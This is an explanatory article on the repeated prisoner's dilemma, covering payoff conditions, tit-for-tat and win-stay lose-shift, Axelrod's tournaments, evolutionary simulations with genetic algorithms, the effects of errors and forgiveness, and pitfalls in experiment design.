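# Evolving cooperation in artificial agents through the repeated prisoner's dilemma

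## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and when cooperation can pay

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners that gave it its name. In the repeated, or iterated, version, the same two players meet over many rounds and can respond to what happened before. For more than forty years, biologists, economists and computer scientists have used this version in simulations with artificial players, where they let the high scorers multiply or learn and watch whether cooperation takes hold. The first players were short hand-written programs, and later ones included neural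 networks, learning agents and language models.

Whether cooperation can take hold at all depends on a few numbers, above all on how likely two players are to meet again.

### A single round

The *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1997) opens with two robbers, Tanya and Cinque, held in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. They would both do better than that if they both stayed silent. In this game, cooperating means staying silent and defecting means confessing.

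Experimenters replace the prison terms with points. T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| A player's points | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
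| Player defects | 5 (T) | 1 (P) |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 point for defecting and none for cooperating. Defecting scores higher in both cases, and the partner can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

A game counts as a prisoner's dilemma when T is above R, R above P, and P above S. The repeated version also requires 2R to be above T + S, so that two players can't do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With the usual values, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

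The order of T and R matters when interpreting an experiment. If R is above T, the game is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Neither gains by deserting a partner who cooperates, so cooperation requires trust but no threat of retaliation, which makes it easier to get than in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

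David Hume described a version of the problem two centuries before RAND. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, one farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other. But once the first farmer has been helped, he has no reason to help in return. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, and both lose their harvests.

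Playing many rounds doesn't solve this by itself. If both players know that a match will last exactly 200 rounds, both defect in round 200, as in a single game, because neither can retaliate afterward. But then nothing that happens in round 199 can change what happens in round 200, so both defect in round 199 as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Two perfectly rational players therefore collect 200 points each when they could have had 600. The argument holds even if the players don't know the exact length, provided they know some maximum.

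A population can also evolve to defect in every round without any reasoning by the players. The online essay *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?* starts with players who cooperate first and then copy their partner's last move. A mutant that detects the final round and defects there does better, so it spreads. Once that mutant is common, one that defects in the last two rounds does better still, and the process continues back to the first round. With the usual payoffs, each of these steps gains the new mutant 2 points a match.

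Cooperation unravels in this way only if players can tell when the end is near. A strategy that remembers only the previous round can't distinguish round 200 from round 20, so cooperation between such strategies may never unravel, even in matches of fixed length. A neural network with a longer memory might learn to recognize when the end is near. People don't seem to follow the argument very closely. When Flood and Dresher had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play a hundred rounds, the two often cooperated.

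The standard remedy is to make the end of the match uncertain. After each round, the same two players play another with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. At δ = 0.9 a match lasts ten rounds on average, but no round is certain to be the last, so backward induction has no known final round to start from.

### The main strategies

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move, or its probability of cooperating, for every history of play. Many strategies in this literature depend only on the previous round. Researchers write each of these memory-one strategies as a first move plus four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round.

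| Strategy | First move | After both cooperated | After only it cooperated | After only the partner cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its own last move after a payoff of T or R and changes it after P or S. Under both strategies, how a player treats its partner depends on how the partner treated it. Biologists call cooperation based on this dependence "direct reciprocity".

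### When tit-for-tat withstands defectors

Let almost everyone play tit-for-tat, and ask whether a rare defector would do better. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, so each can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who always defects gets T in the first round and P in every round after it, which comes to

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Tit-for-tat holds its ground when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

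δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The defector gains 2 points immediately but gives up 2 points in each later round. It breaks even when the expected number of later rounds is one, which occurs at δ = 1/2.

There is a subtler way to exploit tit-for-tat, which is to alternate: defect, cooperate, defect, cooperate. Tit-for-tat is always one step behind, so the alternating player collects T, S, T, S, for an expected total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Comparing that with R/(1 − δ) gives a stricter condition:

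δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

When δ lies between the two thresholds, a tit-for-tat population is safe from players who always defect, but alternating players would spread in it. At δ = 0.6, for example, against a tit-for-tat player, another tit-for-tat player earns 7.5 points, always defect earns 6.5, and the alternating player earns about 7.8.

Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on its partner's last move, so the partner only ever faces two situations, one where tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and one where it is about to defect. A best reply can make the same move each time a situation recurs, so only steady cooperation, steady defection and alternation need checking. Above 2/3, then, nothing does better against tit-for-tat than cooperating. But always cooperate does equally well against it, and this tie is a weakness in tit-for-tat's position that later critics emphasized.

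Win-stay, lose-shift fares worse in the same calculation. Against a player who always defects, it returns to cooperation every other round, so the defector collects T, P, T, P and so on. The threshold becomes (T − R)/(R − P), which equals 1 at the usual payoffs, so always defecting against it earns more than mutual cooperation at any δ below 1. At δ = 0.9 the difference is small, about 31 points against 30, and a slightly lower T or P would remove it. The choice of payoffs can therefore determine which strategy does better in an experiment.

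### How a few reciprocators can spread

A strategy that can withstand invaders cannot necessarily get started among defectors. The expected totals for a whole match at δ = 0.9 are as follows.

| Expected points at δ = 0.9 | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

A lone tit-for-tat player in a population of defectors earns 9 while the others earn 10, because it loses one point in the first round of each match and never gets it back. So always defect also resists rare invaders, whatever the value of δ.

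But tit-for-tat gains far more from meeting another tit-for-tat player than it loses to a defector. Suppose a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and the population is well mixed, so players meet each type in proportion to its share. Let a player's fitness, which determines how many copies of its strategy enter the next generation, be its average total score. Tit-for-tat then earns 30x + 9(1 − x) and always defect earns 14x + 10(1 − x). Tit-for-tat earns more when 16x is greater than 1 − x, which means x is above 1/17, or about 6%. Above that share, tit-for-tat spreads until it takes over the whole population.

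The share of the population that tit-for-tat needs before it starts to grow depends heavily on the continuation probability, δ. At δ = 0.6 it needs half the population, while at δ = 0.99 one player in 197 is enough. An experimenter who picks a high δ therefore makes cooperation easy to reach, and a report that evolved agents "discovered" cooperation means little unless it gives the value of δ.

### What repetition permits

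Cooperation can therefore be stable, but repetition does not guarantee it, because many other outcomes can be stable too. This follows from the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Under the theorem, when δ is high enough, an equilibrium can sustain almost any average payoffs that the game can generate, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, that guarantee is P, or 1 point a round.

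Mutual cooperation at 3 points each meets the condition, as do turn-taking at 2.5 each and some quite unfair arrangements. In one of these, one player cooperates in every round while the other defects in every second round, and each will defect for good if the other departs from the pattern. The exploited player averages 1.5 points and the exploiter 4. At δ = 0.9 neither gains by breaking the pattern, because the exploited player would get only 1 point a round afterward. Mutual defection forever is also an equilibrium.

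The theorem does not show which of these outcomes a population will reach. That depends on where the population starts, how new strategies arise, how often players make mistakes, and luck. Working out the effects of these factors with algebra quickly becomes too hard, so researchers use simulation.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, invited scientists who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs for playing the repeated game. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the results as a "primer" on how to play it well. There were 14 entries, plus a program that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ranked them by total points. Two programs that cooperated throughout would score 600 points each, and two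 that defected throughout would score 200 each. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points per match. The runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, averaged 500.

Entrants knew the length of the matches, and the score table reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) shows signs of backward induction. The programs in second and sixth place each scored 600 against tit-for-tat, which scored 595. Cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two produces exactly these totals. Defecting only in the last round would have earned the programs 602. The extra defection lost them that gain, because defecting one round earlier helps only against partners who already defect at the end.

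*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the second round. The 62 entrants had a full analysis of the first round to learn from, and the random program brought the field to 63. Players no longer knew how long a match would last. Axelrod set a 0.00346 chance of the match ending after each move, for a median of 200 moves. In practice, he drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again.

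Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. "Nice" means never being the first to defect. For the first tournament Axelrod relaxed the definition to include programs that held off until the last few moves, and by that standard the top eight were all nice. Retaliation makes defection unprofitable, forgiveness lets cooperation resume, and clarity lets the other player work out that cooperating is its best course. Tit-for-tat can never score more than the partner it is playing, but it won because it and many different partners did well together.

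Axelrod also replayed the second tournament as an ecology, in which each program's share of the field rose or fell with its score. Exploitative programs did well for a while at the expense of those that never retaliated. As those victims dwindled, the exploitative programs declined too, and the nice, provocable programs took over. No new strategies could appear in this replay, but Axelrod later used a genetic algorithm to generate them.

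Tit-for-tat's win in the first tournament depended heavily on which other programs entered, as Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol) and his co-authors found when they tested the tournament in several ways. Two low-ranking programs, by Downing and Graaskamp, largely determined the ranking of the nice programs. Tit-for-tat scored 597 points against Graaskamp's program, while no other nice entry scored more than 433. Against Downing's, only tit-for-tat and the runner-up scored near 600. When Rapoport and colleagues matched the eight nice programs only with one another, tit-for-tat tied for last place. They also computed the results for every way of splitting the 15 programs into three groups whose winners meet in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of those tournaments, compared with 30% for the Tideman and Chieruzzi program.

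They also object to ranking by points, since most sports count wins, and tit-for-tat won no matches and came last by that measure. This objection matters little for a study of evolution. An animal can outdo every rival it meets and still leave few descendants, so total points are a better stand-in for offspring than wins. The serious problem is that a strategy's ranking depends on which other strategies are in the field.

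The second tournament has held up better, with a similar qualification. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980 code to run on modern machines and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, in effect tit-for-tat with added ways to escape cycles of retaliation, won about 31%, so Axelrod could have had a different winner by chance. The rerun isn't exact, because the code that ran the final tournament is lost. The program that originally came second dropped to twelfth after the researchers fixed a bug in it, and nobody knows whether the bug affected the 1980 result.

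Knight and colleagues then tested whether a few more entrants would have changed the result by adding one to four programs from a modern library of 209. Tit-for-tat was still the most likely winner, with between 61% and 85% of the victories depending on how many programs they added. But when they added all 209, none of the original entries finished in the top 15, and most of the leaders were programs that a computer had optimised by training. They attribute tit-for-tat's success partly to the original field, in which the average program cooperated 75% of the time. Entrants had read about the first tournament, and many wrote programs that would cooperate well with tit-for-tat.

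So the tournaments are good evidence that retaliation combined with forgiveness does well among players who are mostly willing to cooperate, but weak evidence that tit-for-tat is the best strategy. They also had no errors in play, and such errors hurt tit-for-tat.

### From tournaments to biology

In 1981 Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William D. Hamilton applied the argument to biology in "The Evolution of Cooperation", a paper in *Science* that treated payoffs as offspring and strategies as inherited behaviour. A player doesn't need to reason or even have a brain, and Axelrod and Hamilton meant the argument to cover organisms from bacteria to primates. It does require that partners are likely enough to meet again. A player also needs some way to tell a partner that defected on it from one that didn't, which means recognising partners and keeping some trace of the last encounter.

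Axelrod and Hamilton's hardest problem was explaining how cooperation starts. At δ = 0.9, a single mutant reciprocator in a population that always defects earns 9 points while its neighbours earn 10, so it dies out. Axelrod and Hamilton answered that early reciprocators need not have met partners at random. Relatives often live close together, and so may small clusters of the same type. Biologists call it assortment when cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. Suppose members of a small cluster have a share p of their meetings with each other and the rest with defectors, while the defectors mostly meet each other and earn 10. The cluster does better when 30p + 9(1 − p) exceeds 10, so p need only be above 1/21. A cluster whose members have one meeting in twenty with each other can therefore spread, however small its share of the population.

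Defectors can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players by clustering in the same way. The tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, while a defector earns 14 against a tit-for-tat player and 10 against another defector, so it averages at most 14 however much defectors cluster. Tit-for-tat cooperation is therefore easier to establish than to overthrow, at least when there are no errors and these are the only two strategies.

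Researchers now use experiments built on the repeated game for three purposes. Many continue Axelrod and Hamilton's project of trying to explain why cooperation exists in nature. Others study whether living among partners who remember and retaliate could have driven the growth of intelligence, which is harder to argue because tit-for-tat has to store only one bit about each partner. Some propose to shape AI systems this way, hoping that the systems will develop cooperative values. The formulas above give reason for caution about this third use, since each threshold describes a player that cooperates because it expects to meet its partner again. Against tit-for-tat, the same player does better by defecting once δ falls below 1/2.

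## Building a population that evolves strategies

No new strategies could appear when Axelrod replayed his second tournament as an ecology. To let them arise, a simulation has to copy its players imperfectly. The procedure has changed little since the 1980s:

1. Write each strategy in a form that a computer can copy and alter, and fill the first generation with random strategies.
2. Let every player play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a set of opponents.
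3. Turn each player's score into a fitness.
4. Fill the next generation with copies, giving fitter strategies more of them.
5. Change a few of the copies at random.
6. Return to step 2, and continue for dozens or even millions of generations.

In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) evolved a population of strategies with a genetic algorithm, a search method that the computer scientist John Holland had modelled on biological inheritance. The experiment is small enough to follow step by step, and it shows how much the outcome can depend on choices that look like technical details.

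### Writing down a strategy

Axelrod wrote each strategy as a lookup table that gives a move for every possible history of the last three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 such histories, and the table has 64 entries, each either C for cooperate or D for defect. A match starts with no history, so Axelrod added six more letters to specify both players' moves in three imaginary earlier rounds. Each strategy was therefore a string of 70 letters, and there are 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, possible strings.

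A lookup table is easy to read, and a single mutation changes the response to exactly one history. But the table quadruples in size with each additional round remembered, from 256 entries for four rounds to 1,024 for five. Most of these entries cover histories that hardly ever occur, so selection has almost no effect on them.

Other experimenters use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs only two states. Unlike a short lookup table, an automaton can count, so a machine with 20 states can cooperate for 19 rounds and defect in the 20th. But one mutation can redirect the machine into states it has never used and change its behaviour completely.

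A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, so evolution can raise or lower forgiveness a little at a time. The experimenter can also calculate the exact average score in a long match without playing it out. However, a memory-one player can't count or remember anything older than the last round. Later experiments also evolve neural networks, which can remember more but are much harder to interpret.

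### Turning scores into offspring

The simplest copying rule gives each strategy offspring in proportion to its score. Under this rule, adding the same number to every payoff changes the result, even though the players still face the same dilemma. If the experimenter adds 10 points to all four payoffs, steady cooperators earn 13 points a round instead of 3 and steady defectors earn 11 instead of 1, so selection between the two is much weaker.

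Axelrod's rule compared each player's score with the population's average. A player with an average score got one mating, one a standard deviation above average got two, and one a standard deviation below got none. Selection stays strong even when scores are close together, so it can magnify trivial differences.

Each mating produced two offspring by crossover, in which the program cuts both parents' strings at the same place and swaps the ends. If one parent is all Cs and the other all Ds, a cut after the third letter gives one child with three Cs followed by 67 Ds, and another with three Ds followed by 67 Cs. Mutation then changed an average of half a letter per string in each generation. Too few new strategies appear if the mutation rate is too low, while a rate that is too high breaks up good strategies before they can spread. A high rate also keeps producing players whose replies have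 little to do with how their partners treat them, and the best response to such players is to defect.

Population size also matters, because chance can more easily start cooperation, or wipe it out, in a small population. Suppose two players in a population of 20 happen to play tit-for-tat and the other 18 always defect. In matches of 151 rounds, the length Axelrod used, the tit-for-tat players average about 166 points a match and the defectors about 151. The same pair would outscore the defectors in any population smaller than about 300, but in a larger one they would meet too rarely.

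### What evolved against fixed opponents

In Axelrod's main experiment, each strategy played the same eight programs from the second tournament rather than the other strategies in the population. He chose these eight because a program's scores against them accounted for 98% of the variation in scores across the whole field.

| Setting | Axelrod's main experiment |
|---|---|
| Strategies in the population | 20 |
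| Opponents | 8 fixed programs |
| Rounds per match | 151 |
| Generations per run | 50 |
| Runs | 40 |

A run could try at most 1,000 of the 10²¹ possible strategies. Even so, the median player usually scored about as well as tit-for-tat by the end, and the evolved strategies made the same choice as tit-for-tat 95% of the time. The vast majority kept cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation, defected when a partner defected without provocation, and resumed cooperating once the partner did. Most also kept defecting after three rounds of mutual defection.

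In 11 of the 40 runs, the median player did substantially better than tit-for-tat, scoring at least 450 points to its 428. The strategies in these runs broke the rule Axelrod had drawn from his tournaments, never to be the first to defect. They defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, and used the opponent's replies to identify what kind of program it was. With most opponents they then settled into cooperation, but they exploited the one program of the eight that could be exploited. They lost some cooperation with two of the others as a result, but still scored higher overall. None of the programs that people had submitted to the tournament could do this.

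These strategies show that tit-for-tat was not the best possible response to the eight opponents, even though most runs ended with strategies close to it. Axelrod did not conclude that the exploiting strategies were better than tit-for-tat overall. They suited those particular opponents in fixed proportions, and in an ecology they would have reduced the numbers of the program they depended on.

Those runs ended there because the better strategies were hard to reach from tit-for-tat. A reciprocator that mutates to defect in the first round provokes retaliation and gains nothing, unless it already has the right responses to what it learns from the defection. A population that has settled on reciprocity would therefore need several changes at once to improve. The imaginary history at the start of each string also became hard to change. Its values were arbitrary and differed between populations,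 but they became fixed early in each run. The rest of the table then adapted to them, so changing them later would have disrupted the strategy.

Axelrod also ran 40 trials without crossover, in which each player had a single parent. Only 5 produced the substantially better strategies, compared with 11 when players had two parents. He took this as evidence that sexual reproduction helps the search, although the difference only just passes a one-tailed test at the 5% level.

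### What evolved when strategies played each other

Evolution against fixed opponents favours strategies that exploit them. If the members of the population play each other instead, a strategy that exploits its neighbours will soon be playing mostly copies of itself. Axelrod ran this version ten times, and cooperation fell before it rose. Few players in a random population respond to how others treat them, and defecting scores best against unresponsive players, so defection spread and scores dropped. After 10 or 20 generations, the trend began to reverse. Some players had evolved to return cooperation when they met it, and they did well with each other while losing little to the defectors. As these players spread, scores rose.

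Hourigan and Eck, in *The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness" in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same dip and recovery with a different encoding. They evolved 100 automata with 20 states each, playing 100 rounds per match, and averaged the results of 100 trials. Cooperation fell for about the first 50 generations, then rose to a plateau where both players cooperated in about 91% of rounds. In a separate run of 5,000 generations, the share of players that were never the first to defect swung between nearly none and nearly all, partly because a population can lose retaliation through drift when nobody is defecting.

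Hourigan and Eck also ran twelve populations and turned 15% of each generation into defectors to keep retaliation useful. When the populations were isolated, players that were never the first to defect did not appear in some of them in 1,000 generations. When neighbouring populations could exchange migrants, such players became established in one population by generation 80 and had spread to all twelve by generation 800. Each version was run only once, so the timing means little, but the contrast suggests that an isolated population can fail to cooperate because it never produces the right mutants.

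The payoffs can matter more than any of these settings. In 1993 David Fogel published experiments in which automata with up to eight states evolved by mutation alone. He varied the reward for selfish behaviour between series of trials. Depending on the payoffs, mutual cooperation was inevitable, improbable or apparently random, and he could reliably predict which from the payoff table. All of these games were prisoner's dilemmas, so evolving cooperation under one set of payoffs does not show that the repeated prisoner's dilemma produces cooperation in general.

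### What errors do

Axelrod's players never made mistakes. Animals and people do, and even rare errors change which strategies succeed. Suppose two players are cooperating and A defects by accident:

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players (A, B) | Two win-stay, lose-shift players (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error | C, C | C, C |
| A's error | D, C | D, C |
| One round later | C, D | D, D |
| Two rounds later | D, C | C, C |
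| Three rounds later | C, D | C, C |

The tit-for-tat players go on taking turns to punish each other until someone makes another mistake. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, mutual cooperation returns. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by accident, both defect from then on. Each of these is equally likely, and one more error by either player sends the pair back from mutual cooperation or mutual defection to taking turns. Over a long match the two therefore spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in taking turns. Their average is

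(R + P)/4 + (T + S)/4 = (3 + 1)/4 + (5 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points a round,

which is 25% below the 3 points for steady cooperation. Two players who toss a coin for every move would do just as well.

The result is the same however rare errors are, provided the match is long enough to contain many of them. In a short match, most pairs never make one. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, only about 5% of 151-round matches are free of errors, compared with about 83% of matches at δ = 0.9. A simulation with short matches can therefore include errors and still hardly test their effect.

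Win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation two rounds after the error. A has earned T and repeats its defection, while B has earned S and switches to defecting. Both then earn P, so both switch back to cooperating. This timing depends on A registering the move it actually made. If A is a two-state automaton that tracks only its partner's moves, it continues as if it had cooperated, and recovery takes one round longer.

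### How much to forgive

Another remedy is to let tit-for-tat overlook some defections. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with some probability q after its partner defects. The larger q is, the sooner two such players recover from an error. But a player that forgives too often can be exploited, which sets two limits on q in a long match.

One limit comes from partners who defect once and then return to cooperating. Such a partner gains T − R in the round when it defects. In the next round it faces retaliation with probability 1 − q, which costs it R − S. The defection doesn't pay as long as T − R is no larger than (1 − q)(R − S), which means

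q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

The other limit comes from partners who always defect. They meet cooperation in a share q of rounds, so they average P + q(T − P). This must not exceed R, which means

q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

The most forgiving strategy that satisfies both conditions has

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = 1/3.

Generous tit-for-tat forgives one defection in three on average. It must choose which ones at random, because a partner who could predict them could exploit them. Two such players take an average of three rounds to return to cooperation after an error. The limit on q, the probability of forgiving a defection, falls as matches get shorter. It is about 0.26 when the probability of another round, δ, is 0.9, and zero when δ is 2/3, which leaves ordinary tit-for-tat.

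Even if a population would do well with this strategy, evolution might not produce it. In 1992 the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported a simulation in *Nature* that tested whether it would. According to *Forgiveness Math*, a Discover magazine report based on interviews with them, they started with 100 random strategies, some more forgiving than others, and let the successful ones multiply. At first the generous strategies won every time. Then Nowak discovered that the random number generator he had written was biased and had been producing some strategies, including tit-for-tat, too often. When he corrected it, always defect won instead.

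The corrected result follows from how often random strategies forgive defection. If the probability of forgiving is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average random strategy forgives half of all defections. A player that always defects earns about 3 points a round against these strategies, as much as it could get from steady cooperation. By the time the players it exploits have died out, too few strict retaliators are left to challenge it.

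After two weeks of these defeats, Nowak and Sigmund found that adding tit-for-tat as about 1% of the starting population reversed the outcome. Always defect still dominated for about 100 generations, while a small group of tit-for-tat players barely survived. Once the easy victims were nearly gone, the defectors mostly met each other, and tit-for-tat spread. The stricter tit-for-tat then lost ground to generous tit-for-tat, which did better among reciprocators who sometimes made mistakes and had taken over by about generation 300.

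### Win-stay, lose-shift takes over

The players in the 1992 simulation responded only to their partner's last move, so they could not have evolved win-stay, lose-shift, which also depends on the player's own last move. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) removed this restriction by evolving populations of memory-one strategies, which can respond to both players' last moves. Mutation supplied new strategies, and to their surprise, the most successful under this new encoding was win-stay, lose-shift.

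They give two reasons for its success. It corrects mistakes, as generous tit-for-tat also does, and it exploits players who cooperate unconditionally. If it defects against one by accident, it earns T and keeps defecting. Unlike tit-for-tat, it therefore stops unconditional cooperators from spreading through the population, which would let defectors invade.

Players who always defect can still exploit it, collecting T and P in turn. In a long match this pays less than mutual cooperation only if

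2R > T + P.

The usual payoffs only just miss this condition, because both sides equal 6. Raising R from 3 to 3.1 would satisfy it, as would a slight change in the strategy. Suppose that after mutual defection the player cooperates with probability x, where win-stay, lose-shift always cooperates. A partner who always defects then meets cooperation in a share x/(1 + x) of rounds. At the usual payoffs, the defector's average payoff is below 3 for any x below 1. This change can evolve in a population whose strategies have adjustable probabilities, although players then take slightly longer to recover from errors. It can't evolve in a population of strict lookup tables that remember only one round.

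A population of memory-one strategies may never settle down. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) showed in *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation* that the shares of such strategies can rise and fall in regular cycles or chaotically, and that the overall level of cooperation swings with them. Small, repeated invasions by mutants can change the pattern. The level of cooperation in the final generation may then depend mostly on when the experimenter stopped the run.

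### Letting memory grow

In all of these experiments, the researcher decided in advance how much a player could remember. Kristian Lindgren, a Swedish physicist, let memory evolve as well in a model he published in 1991. The economist Arthur describes the model in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*. A fixed number of players all play each other and occasionally make mistakes, and mutation can lengthen a player's memory as well as change its moves.

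Lindgren's players began with the simplest lookup tables, which had two entries, one for each possible last move by the partner. A mutation could change a single entry or double the whole table by adding a second copy of it. The doubled table had room for one more remembered move, but since its two halves were identical, the player behaved exactly as before. Later mutations could then change one half, so the player started to use the extra memory. Similarly, a duplicated gene in a living thing can take on a new function. Another kind of mutation cut a table in half, so memory could also shrink.

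In the simulations, one mix of strategies could hold for a long time and then abruptly give way to another, sometimes with large extinctions. Strategies with longer memories often replaced those with shorter ones, and some runs reached a strategy that no rare mutant could displace. The successful strategies of this kind remembered four moves, two by each player. After an accidental defection, both players defected for two rounds and then went back to cooperating.

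The payoffs explain the second round of punishment. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player who defects once earns T and then P, or 6 points over two rounds, the same as if it had cooperated. With two rounds of mutual defection, it earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over three rounds instead of 9. The extra memory let the players punish for long enough to make defection unprofitable while still recovering from mistakes. Raising R slightly would have let win-stay, lose-shift do the same with less memory. The model also didn't penalize players for using more memory, whereas a brain takes energy to maintain.

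### Common faults in the design

It is easy to run a simulation too few times. The unusually effective strategies in Axelrod's main experiment appeared in 11 of 40 runs, so a researcher who stopped after three runs would have had about a 38% chance of seeing none. Axelrod acknowledged that he discovered tit-for-tat could be beaten in that setting only because he repeated the simulation. His experiment with evolving opponents had only ten runs. An outcome that occurs in one run in ten has about a 35% chance of not appearing in ten runs, so the dip and recovery he found may not be the only possible outcome.

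Hand-picked opponents cause a different problem, because strategies adapt to them. If the opponents also evolve, strategies can't adapt to a fixed list, but the population may still adapt only to itself. *The Exploitation of Cooperation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* dealt with this by evolving strategies against each other and then testing them against a wider range of opponents they had not met. In *Complete Classes of Strategies for the Classical Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu (1998) were more systematic and used a program to generate large numbers of strategies. There are only 32 lookup tables for deterministic strategies that remember one round, counting the first move, so an experimenter can include them all.

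Large collections of existing strategies now make such tests easy. The open-source library used to rerun Axelrod's second tournament has grown to more than 250 strategies, according to *A new preprint* (2025), a post about the rerun. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025) summarises a study that ran thousands of tournaments with over 195 strategies. Strategies that had done well in Axelrod's setting often failed against more varied opponents, and success depended heavily on adapting to the environment. This is a reason to report how an evolved strategy scores against opponents from outside the population that produced it, as well as within that population.

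A fixed number of rounds can also spoil an experiment, but only if the players can detect the last round. Axelrod's 151 rounds did no harm because his players remembered only the previous three. Hourigan and Eck's automata had 20 states and played 100 rounds. Against a partner who always cooperates, a 20-state automaton must start repeating itself within 20 rounds, so it can't defect in round 100 without having defected earlier. An automaton with 100 states could defect only in round 100, and so could a neural network that receives the round number as an input. With players like these, ending each match at random is safer.

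## Testing whether evolved cooperation lasts

A population that has evolved to cooperate may not keep cooperating, as the swings in Hourigan and Eck's 5,000-generation run showed. Experimenters can use several tests to check whether cooperation lasts.

| Test | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|
| Rare mutants | Add a few copies of another strategy and see whether they spread |
| Neutral drift | Run the simulation long enough for strategies that score the same as the common one to build up by chance |
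| Exploiters | Add strategies designed to earn more than their partners |
| Unfamiliar opponents | Score the evolved strategy against players from outside its population |
| Changed payoffs | Repeat the run with different payoffs, or let the payoffs evolve |

At δ = 0.9, no rare mutant does better against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat does. The trouble comes from mutants that do equally well.

### How drift lets defectors in

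In a population of tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points a match, like everyone else. Because the two strategies score the same, selection favors neither, and the share of players who always cooperate rises and falls by chance. Biologists call this neutral drift. An experimenter who recorded only the players' moves would see steady cooperation and miss the change.

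The change matters when a defector appears. It earns 14 points against tit-for-tat, but 50 against a player who always cooperates. If a share y of the population always cooperates, the defector averages

14(1 − y) + 50y = 14 + 36y.

The residents earn 30, so the defector does better once y exceeds 16/36, or 4/9.

Drift rarely carries a mutant that far. If players die one at a time and each is replaced by a copy of another, the descendants of a single unconditional cooperator have about a 1 in 9 chance of reaching 4/9 of a population of 20, and a 1 in 445 chance in a population of 1,000. But the larger population produces 50 times as many mutants, so the effects roughly cancel. If one copy in 10,000 mutates into an unconditional cooperator, the population becomes vulnerable about once in 4,500 generations, whatever its size, so a run of a few hundred generations would probably end before this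 happened.

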